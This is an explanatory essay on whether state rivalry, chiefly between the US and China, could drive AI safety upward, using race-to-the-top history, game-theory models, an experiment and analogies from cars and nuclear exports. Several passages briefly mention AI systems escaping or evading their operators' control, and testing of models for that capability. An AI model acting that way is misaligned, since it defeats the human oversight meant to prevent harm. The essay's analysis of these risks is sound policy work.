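# Can rivalry between states produce a race to the top on AI safety?

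## What a race to the top on AI safety would be

A race to the top is competition in which each rival gains by raising its safety standard, which leads the others to raise theirs. A race to the bottom works the same way, except that rivals gain by lowering their standards. Both phrases are common in debates about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the rivalry between the United States and China to build it. Safety in these debates means a low chance that an AI system causes serious harm through misuse, malfunction or escape from human control.

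The usual expectation is a race to the bottom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner and competitors cut theirs to keep up, until all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer and hold roughly the same competitive positions as before. Among states, competition puts pressure on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view, held by some in both the United States and China, that governments should minimize regulation because the decisive aim is to reach frontier capabilities before the adversary does.

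In a race to the top, the same competition between states would reward safety. If customers, allies and other governments prefer systems that have been shown to be safe, a state that has such systems takes business and influence from a rival that doesn't, and the rival has to improve. The states may again end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other, but with safer systems.

### Where the phrase comes from

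The phrase comes from American corporate law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case Liggett v. Lee, described the states' competition for incorporations as a race of laxity. William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, developed a theory of this competition in 1974. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein 2000) recounts that Cary started from Delaware's dominance. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated there, and corporation services brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Cary argued that because managers choose where a company incorporates, Delaware favoured them over shareholders, and any other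 state that wanted the business would have to do the same. He called this a "race to the bottom" and asked for federal minimum standards.

Ralph Winter, then a law professor, answered in 1977 that the states did compete, but in the other direction. He argued that when investors see that a state's law is bad for them, they pay less for shares in companies under it. Those companies face a higher cost of capital than their competitors, earn less, and watch their share price fall. A low share price invites a takeover, and the new owner can move the company to a state with better law. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore choose law that investors like, and states that want incorporations supply it. Winter put "Race for the Top" in the title of a 1989 article. *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2002) quotes a 1995 claim of "a broad consensus" that the competition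 ran to the top, or at least toward it.

Loewenstein doubted that states compete for incorporations, as Cary and Winter both assumed. He argued that hardly anyone outside Delaware profits from winning incorporations, and that other states had made little effort to copy Delaware's fast specialist court, which gives companies a good reason to incorporate there. In his view, legislators mostly wrote corporate law according to their own idea of good policy. Winter's race to the top depends on investors who can read the law and pay less for shares if it is bad, and buyers of AI have no comparable way to respond to safety rules. Loewenstein's objection also implies that AI safety standards can rise in several places at once without a race.

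Later writers extended the phrase to environmental and consumer rules, where strict standards in California, and then in the European Union (the "Brussels effect"), spread to other jurisdictions. AI companies use it for competition among themselves. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the company's way of competing in the market could start a race to the top on safety. Anthropic lists this aim among its values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which describes a dynamic in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems".

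Anthropic's main evidence for a race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy was an early safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic (2026), introducing the third version, wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months. The similarity is also weak evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced the others, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain it, as Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics*. Companies can also imitate a rival that weakens its policy. The third version cut Anthropic's unilateral commitments back to ones it considers achievable, and researchers in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* worried that other companies would use the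 change as an excuse to weaken their own.

Competition between firms in one country differs from competition between states. A legislature can order every developer in its territory to publish a safety framework, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom but finds this hard outside a sovereign state. States also compete for military power, and customers' preference for safer chatbots is unlikely to outweigh that. Even a clear success among American firms would therefore only partly support the claim about states.

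### Who would be racing

Both governments and firms would take part in a race to the top between states. Firms build the models, publish the test results and collect the revenue. Governments write the rules, decide who may buy, and gain or lose influence with other states. A government could start the race by tightening its rules to make its firms' products easier to trust abroad, or a company could start it by raising its own standard to beat a foreign competitor. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du find laboratories and governments in the same prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would do better by holding back together.

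Firms have also helped create the rivalry they cite. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which the technology executive Alexandr Wang told the new president "America Must Win the AI War", and how large companies have pushed the same story in newspaper ads and white papers. A firm that wants lighter rules has a reason to describe every rule as helping China, regardless of how much it burdens firms.

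In late 2026 the United States and China are the two countries building the most advanced AI systems, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that American companies mostly keep their frontier models closed and rely on superior chips and data centres, while China seeks wide adoption abroad of cheaper, open models. Much of the binding American law on frontier AI comes from the states, notably California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported in May that the leading companies and the Trump administration had pushed for one federal standard instead, though the companies were becoming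 more receptive to state laws as these grew more alike. China has the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, according to Sheehan, including mandatory registration and testing of models. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China still has no single national AI statute, but that officials plan to speed one up. The European Union matters more as a regulator and a market than as a developer of AI. Its AI Act, with the code of practice under it, also covers foreign developers that want to sell there.

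### The argument in four premises

For rivalry among these powers to raise safety, four things have to be true:

1. Customers, allies or other governments care about safety.
2. They can observe it, including the parts that bear on catastrophe.
3. The reward exceeds what a rival gains by moving faster.
4. Rivals answer by improving their own safety, not by other means.

There is some sign that buyers care about safety. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But people may have downloaded the app more out of sympathy after a political fight than from a judgement about risk. They were also consumers choosing among apps, whereas a race to the top between states depends on foreign buyers and governments choosing between countries.

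A model's safety is harder to observe than its reliability. Users notice when a model is unreliable, and *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive who promised fixes on a Sunday after users complained. But ordinary use does not reveal whether a model could help design a pathogen or would evade its operators under the right conditions. In this respect safety is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The developer may not know either. Anthropic, with full access to its own models, wrote in 2026 that it was substantially uncertain whether some of them had passed its capability thresholds, and that a wet-lab trial on biological risk had left the answer ambiguous.

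Suspicion between states makes safety even harder to judge. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could not check whether China honoured any AI commitment: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Sheehan is more optimistic. He thinks officials in a sustained dialogue can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he grants that this doesn't guarantee action. A buyer would need to know much more than that to compare the safety of two models.

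People disagree most sharply about whether the reward for safety can outweigh the loss of speed, because those who expect one winner see little that could make up for losing. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, wants the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning imperfect agreement between what humans want and what the AI does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt. If so, a modest reward would be enough. Formal models of races make this comparison exact, and the result depends heavily on how large the prize for coming first is and how much safety slows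 development.

The effects of caring about safety, seeing it and rewarding it also multiply. Suppose buyers would pay a large premium for a safer model but can recognise one only a tenth of the time, and gain nothing from guessing. The developer can then expect about a tenth of the premium, which it must weigh against the full delay from making the model safer.

Even when the reward for safety is large, a rival can respond without making its own models safer. It can cut its price, block exports, or attack the other side's good faith. The Associated Press reported that Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and that Beijing accused Washington of trying to build a monopoly. Each government was disputing the other's trustworthiness, and neither accusation made a model safer.

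What happens depends on which premise is false. If outsiders cannot see how safe a state's AI is, competition may make states look safer without making them safer. If speed gives a state a bigger advantage than safety does, the careful state falls behind and is tempted to stop being careful. If the rival responds with something other than a higher safety standard of its own, only one side's standard rises.

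### What else sells as trust

Governments and companies offer foreign buyers "trusted" AI, a term that covers at least four qualities. One is safety, which concerns what the system might do, such as escape human control. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recently commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could do that.

Security means protecting data, networks and models against theft, spying and sabotage. The standard example is the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. According to a RAND report cited by Anthropic, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Security affects safety because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. But a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps a customer build a weapon.

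Reliability of supply is confidence that a foreign government or firm will not cut off a customer's access. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A data-centre owner in one of those countries has learned about the reliability of American supply, but not about the safety of American models.

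Political control of content is different again. Draft rules from China's National Data Administration, summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), would forbid AI companies to generate output that contradicts mainstream values, as well as output that endangers national security or violates privacy. In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan similarly called for federal safety frameworks to drop references to misinformation, climate change and diversity. Both governments can present such rules as making AI trustworthy.

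Confusing safety with other qualities, such as reliable supply, would make the evidence misleading. A foreign ministry may pick a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, because nobody can switch it off. That choice rewards reliable supply and may even work against safety, since a user who can alter a model can also remove its safeguards.

### Three look-alikes and a test

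Rival governments can make AI safer without a race to the top, for example by negotiating. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The deal is weak; Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls it "the lowest imaginable bar", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two leaders' opposed positions on global rules that same day. But it is still a bargain in which each side accepts a limit because the other does.

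Shared fear of a danger can also lead rivals to reduce it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both feared that a misunderstanding could lead to a launch. In the state-run Global Times, Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* makes a similar appeal about AI, citing Chinese experts who say that no "winner" can escape the risks. Zhang and Du apply the reasoning to cyber incidents that spread through common software and supply chains. By their reasoning, the United States does not need to trust China to want such incidents contained.

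Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", is the idea most similar to a race to the top, though it is not one. Each state advances the technology and also reduces its risks because it believes that its own national security requires this, "regardless of what the other does". Each country makes the important decisions domestically. Sheehan wants the two governments to talk, so that neither assumes the other has abandoned safety altogether. But he would reject any Chinese offer of more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a concession fails. Like those who stress shared danger, he also worries about catastrophes that cross borders.

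Sheehan's proposal is far from a race. He writes that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. A state competing on safety would have a reason to keep that technique to itself.

| | Why the state acts | If the rival does nothing | If the rival does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the top | To win more trust than the rival | It keeps its advantage | Its advantage shrinks, and it has reason to go further |
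| Negotiated cooperation | To obtain the rival's promise | It withdraws or never starts | It keeps its side of the bargain |
| Fear of a shared danger | To prevent harm that would reach both | It still acts, and presses or helps the rival | The danger falls, and so does the pressure |
| AI safety in parallel | To protect its own security | It acts anyway | It carries on as before |

A safety measure counts as part of a race to the top if the state would not have taken it without a rival to outdo. If the state would have taken it anyway, the measure belongs with shared danger or with safety in parallel. A negotiated limit also requires a rival, but the state accepts the limit to get the rival to match it, not to outdo the rival.

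The test is hard to apply to China's planned legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Thorbecke argues that a party preoccupied with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. That motive has nothing to do with America, so it points to safety in parallel. But she also thinks debates abroad put pressure on Chinese companies. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, the official who announced the plan urged countries to build confidence in one another's AI systems while China goes on encouraging open models, which have spread widely abroad. So the law might exist even without a rival, but rivalry could make it stricter, earlier or more public. In mixed cases like this, the useful question is how much of the measure the rivalry explains.

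Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rival, so whether rivalry led to a safety measure has to be inferred from evidence such as the measure's timing and audience. A test report that a developer publishes soon after a foreign competitor's, and then shows to foreign buyers, looks like competition. A rule that regulators enforce at home and never mention abroad looks like Sheehan's parallel track.

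## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

Several researchers have built formal models of when competitors in an AI race cut corners on safety. Most of these models leave out customers, so a competitor gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of disaster. They show how strong the incentive to move fast is, and so how large a reward for safety would have to be to offset it.

### A race without customers

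*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, its skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

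A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. Its risk of causing a disaster if it wins also rises by ε, but this added risk counts against the change only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

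More teams therefore mean less safety. A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same. With e and μ both at 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Two teams with half that enmity choose full safety.

### What knowing the rival's progress does

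Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk in most versions of this model. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams compensate by dropping precautions. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of at most s − Δ, which the runner-up compares with s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which makes these two values equal, so the runner-up gains nothing by trying to win. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions, even though it always wins.

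The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team rarely comes first among five.

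A race to the top needs outsiders, such as buyers, to see how safe each rival's AI is. The dangerous knowledge in the theoretical model is about capability, but in practice it's hard to publish safety information without revealing capability too. A developer that reports how it tested an AI system for help with pathogens also tells its rivals roughly what the system can do.

Later models are more favorable to openness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. The states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms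 adjust their pace over time, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their internal capabilities until deployment.

The difference probably arises because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and expecting a response discourages the rival from speeding up. States that observe each other for years are more like the firms that can respond, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy between them.

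### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can also wait. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises by chance through three levels, and at the third the state has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives it the best chance of winning but also carries the highest chance of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, again called enmity, which is always less than 1.

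In this setting, research that makes the technology safer can raise the total risk. Each deployment becomes less likely to end in disaster, but some states that held back their most capable version only because it was so dangerous become more willing to use it. Economists call this risk compensation.

The paper works through a case with enmity at 0.3 and one state a level ahead. If deploying the most capable version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use only the weaker version. Solving the model at the same settings shows that if research lowers the danger of a full deployment from 22 to 16 percent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further research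 does lower that chance, because neither state is still holding back.

Better safety technology is more likely to help when enmity is high. Bitter rivals would deploy dangerous AI anyway, so making it safer reduces the harm without changing their behaviour.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder form of the same effect among AI companies in one country. In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The starting assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when all three race, come from a scenario and are not estimates. When Gan raises every company's share for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies respond by raising their share for capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to about 54 percent, but by less than it would have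 if they had not sped up. So even in a race to the top, more spending on safety is poor evidence of lower risk unless one also knows how the spender changed its speed.

A second surprising result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that total risk can fall when the state that is behind catches up. Two level states may both be cautious, since each can hope to win with a version of the technology it understands. A state one step behind can't, so its only chance is to gamble on the most advanced version it has. If enmity is high and even less advanced technology works fairly well, the total risk falls when this state catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too weak to gain by gambling, it waits, and the risk rises as it draws level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes a similar asymmetry, in which the leader may pause from a position of strength and the laggard is tempted to cut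 corners.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help the laggard, because the same help could make a harmless laggard reckless. They prefer measures that reduce enmity, which never increase risk in their model.

### A worked example with buyers

None of these competitors can lose a customer by being reckless. A small example shows what changes when they can.

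Two states each choose to be Careful or Fast. They compete for the military and political advantage of leading in AI, a prize worth W = 100. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of the prize. A Fast state beats a Careful one 80 percent of the time. Each Fast state also raises the risk of disaster, which lowers the expected value for each state by 10. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

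If both states are Careful, each expects 50. If both are Fast, each expects 50 minus two disaster losses of 10, or 30. If only one is Fast, it expects 80 − 10 = 70 and its rival expects 20 − 10 = 10.

| A state's own choice | Its payoff if the rival is Careful | Its payoff if the rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 10 |
| Fast | 70 | 30 |

Fast is 20 better in both columns, so each state chooses it whatever the rival does. They end up with 30 each when they could have had 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma and the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

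The states also compete for an export market worth M. If they make the same choice, they split it equally. If one is Careful and the other Fast, the Careful state wins the market with probability q, which measures how well buyers can tell which state is Careful. At q = 1 they can always tell, and at q = 0.5 they are guessing.

If its rival is Careful, a state gets half the market, 0.5M, by being Careful too and (1 − q)M by being Fast. The difference in favour of Careful is (q − 0.5)M. If the rival is Fast, the state gets qM by being Careful and 0.5M by being Fast, so the difference is again (q − 0.5)M.

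For a prize of any size, being Fast raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points (from 50 to 80, or from 20 to 50) and adds 10 to its expected loss from disaster. The gain from being Fast is therefore 0.3W − 10. Careful is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

(q − 0.5)M > 0.3W − 10.

| Strategic prize W | How well buyers can tell, q | Market M needed for Careful to be better |
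|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | above 50 |
| 100 | 0.6 | above 200 |
| 100 | 0.5 | no market is large enough |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | above 725 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | above 2,900 |

If M = 60 and q = 0.9, two Careful states get 80 each. A state that switches to Fast gets 70 from the prize, net of disaster, and 6 from the market, for a total of 76. It therefore does better by staying Careful, even without a promise from its rival, a treaty or inspections, which is much of the attraction of a race to the top.

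The inequality also shows how much a race to the top depends on buyers. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the market must be four times as large. If buyers choose the Fast state's products more than half the time, perhaps because they are more capable, q is below 0.5 and a larger market makes the race worse. A large prize is just as much of an obstacle. At W = 1,000, even discerning buyers have to offer a market worth nearly three quarters of the prize.

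Rivals may also disagree about what the prize is worth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose one state values the prize at 100 and the other at 1,000, with q at 0.9. A market of 100 would make the first state Careful but leave the second Fast. The Careful state would win most of the customers, but losing them would matter little to the Fast state.

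Fear of disaster can be enough to make a state careful, even without any market. Each state in the example expects to lose 10 from its own speed. If it expected to lose more than 30, Careful would be the better choice even with M at zero, and the dilemma would disappear. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay that disputes the usual framing, lets readers enter their own probability of doom. Two people who disagree only about the danger can therefore believe they are looking at different games. The outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on the size of the danger, along with how fast safety advances and what firms earn along the way. Racing is the only stable outcome when these are low, and restraint is the only one when they are high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

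The example leaves out several things that matter for states. It treats the prize and the market as separate, though a state that wins the prize might be able to take the market as well. It gives the Fast state no way to fight back by cutting prices or blocking exports. And because it has only two choices, it can show whether the first step benefits the state that takes it, but not whether each improvement would prompt another.

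### An experiment with human players

Models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis included 338 people in 172 pairs.

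Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

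Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe in about 56 percent of decisions in both groups, which differed by 0.03 standard deviations. In the group with a 10 percent maximum, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions. That is about a third of a standard deviation above the other two groups, a small to moderate effect.

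The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the participant had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again.

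Even the imitation effect depends on how the data are analysed. In a further analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that a participant who had just played Safe would play Unsafe next by a factor of only about 1.3. This result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

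A laboratory game can show that a mechanism is possible among people, and it can provide evidence against a theory that relies on a simple human reaction. This one weakens the hope that greater danger is enough to make competitors careful, since raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent changed almost nothing. It cannot show how strongly governments would react, because they decide through institutions, over years, with intelligence services and domestic opponents, and for stakes much larger than a bonus of a few pounds. Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself caused the Unsafe choices. And the setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

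The most important omission for a race to the top is the customer. In the worked example's terms, the players had a large W and no M. An experimenter could add buyers who recognise the Safe company with probability q, and see whether players switch near the point that the inequality predicts. The test would need human players, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models through the same race and found that they behaved more extremely than people do.

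### How many rivals

In a pure race, more competitors usually mean more danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Each company bears only part of the harm its speed can cause, and that part shrinks as more companies join. Each new entrant also gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from. With three companies, each accepts a month's delay only if it removes about 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they decided together.

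Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. The paper finds that consolidation improves matters in some circumstances.

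Governments can push companies to merge, but they can't reduce the number of rival states that way. The number of states at the frontier depends on who can afford the chips and talent, and on how far the leaders let their technology spread. The danger of the race depends on more than how many states compete. When Stafford and colleagues extend their model to three states, one leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement if enmity is low. If enmity is high and even the laggards' technology works well, a three-way tie is safer.

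These results all come from races in which no customers pay for safety, and Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs. When buyers care about safety, a monopoly removes the pressure to outrun rivals, but also the risk of losing customers to a safer competitor. In the worked example, a state without rivals would keep the whole prize and the whole market whatever it chose, so only its own expected loss of 10 would favour Careful. That loss is enough reason to choose Careful if speed brings the state no benefit, but a real monopolist might want faster revenue or better weapons, and foreign buyers who disliked the risk would have no other supplier.

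Competition for customers therefore needs at least two sellers, but a third can make it less effective. Suppose the example has three states, with the prize W still worth 100 and the same odds as before. A Fast state is four times as likely as a Careful one to take the prize, and a Careful state is nine times as likely as a Fast one to take the market. A state with two Fast rivals gains by turning Careful once M exceeds about 25, because it becomes the only safe seller. With one Careful and one Fast rival, M must exceed about 46. With two Careful rivals, M must exceed about 83, because the state would share the safety-minded buyers with both. At M = 60, both states would be Careful if there were only two. With three, two would be Careful and the other would stay Fast, which would leave each of the three with an expected loss of 10 from disaster.

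## What earlier rivalries did to safety and other standards

The worked example leaves out how buyers become able to recognise a careful seller, and what a careless seller does once it starts to lose customers. Earlier rivalries over cars, nuclear reactors, vaccines and civil rights provide some evidence on both. The rivalry over cars was mainly between companies from different countries, while governments competed directly in the other three.

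### Car crash tests

In 2005 the Landwind X6, an SUV priced at about €15,000, became the first Chinese car on sale in Europe. When ADAC, Germany's largest motoring association, ran one into a barrier at 64 kilometres per hour, the result was the worst it had recorded in a frontal test. The frame collapsed, and engineers had to cut off part of the dummy's legs to get it out, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Chinese SUV’s ‘catastrophic’ crash-test results* (2005).

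The importer replied that the car complied fully with EU regulations and had passed another crash test, run by the German inspection agency TÜV (China Daily, 2005). Both results may have been sound, because EU law set its frontal test at 56 kilometres per hour, and a car at 64 hits the barrier with about 30 percent more energy. Legal approval showed only that the car met a minimum standard, so buyers could not use it to compare the car with others.

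The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, makes that comparison. It is an independent body that crashes new cars under stricter conditions than the law requires and publishes a rating of up to five stars. Its ratings, and ADAC's tests under the same rules, trace the progress of Chinese exports:

| Model | Year | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landwind X6 | 2005 | ADAC | Its worst frontal result to that date |
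| Brilliance BS6 | 2007 | ADAC, under Euro NCAP rules | 1 star |
| Landwind CV9 | 2010 | Euro NCAP | 2 stars |
| Qoros 3 | 2013 | Euro NCAP | 5 stars |

Bad crash-test results had commercial consequences. Just Auto quoted an ADAC official as saying that the Landwind stopped being sold in Europe after the 2005 test. *Brilliance dull in crash test* (McCormick, 2007) reports that when the Brilliance failed, its importer promised safety improvements and SAIC, another Chinese manufacturer, delayed its own European launch. SAIC's car had not failed a test, so Brilliance's published score seems to have influenced SAIC's plans.

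The reports also exposed empty claims to buyers. Landwind said it had revamped the CV9 to meet "the strictest European safety standards", but Euro NCAP (2010) found it poorly equipped beside its competitors. What Car?'s *Poor crash test results for Chinese car* noted that it had no side airbag, head protection device or electronic stability control. Any manufacturer could see from this which equipment to add.

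Three years later the Qoros 3 scored 95 percent for protecting adults, 87 for children, 77 for pedestrians and 81 for safety-assistance systems. CarAdvice's *Qoros 3 sedan* (2013) reported that it was the best performer of 2013 up to then. But Qoros was a new company, and WardsAuto reported that the contractor Magna Steyr had designed and engineered the car in Europe. The score therefore shows that a Chinese entrant thought European-level safety worth paying for, not that Landwind or Brilliance learned to build safer cars.

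Top ratings later became common. InsideEVs counted 28 cars that Euro NCAP tested in one recent year. Eighteen earned five stars, and 13 of those were made in China, though they may include Western brands. Some Chinese models still do badly in Euro NCAP's tests, including the Dongfeng Box, a small electric car.

Crash protection is much like a credence good, because most owners never have a serious crash, and those who do can't tell how they would have fared in another car. Testing by organizations that sold no cars let buyers compare protection before they paid. That independence mattered because European manufacturers stood to gain from Chinese failures. DW's *Chinese Car Crumples* (2007) reported that the Brilliance result eased German companies' fears of a Chinese "invasion". If those companies had published the result themselves, buyers would have had good reason to doubt it.

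Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of safety standards rising, but it was more catching up than racing. Chinese manufacturers reached a level that European cars had already reached, and there is no evidence here that European manufacturers then improved further in response. High scores also didn't guarantee sales, since Qoros never built a significant business in Europe. Companies needed good safety to enter the market, but they still had to win customers on price, brand and design.

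### Nuclear reactor exports

Rivalry had the opposite effect on reactor exports for three decades. The standard here was control over what buyers did with the technology, not protection against accidents. A country that buys a reactor for electricity can also use it to make plutonium for weapons, if it has a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing). Enriching uranium is the other route to a bomb. Suppliers can refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, or insist on safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that would reveal military use.

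*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition among suppliers weakened controls on nuclear exports. Suppliers compete for the same sales, so a buyer can play them off against each other on price, quality and terms of use. A supplier known for strict safeguards risks losing contracts to one with looser safeguards. The great powers want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the best way for them to do this is to organise suppliers into a cartel with common rules. But intense rivalry between the great powers makes a cartel hard to form.

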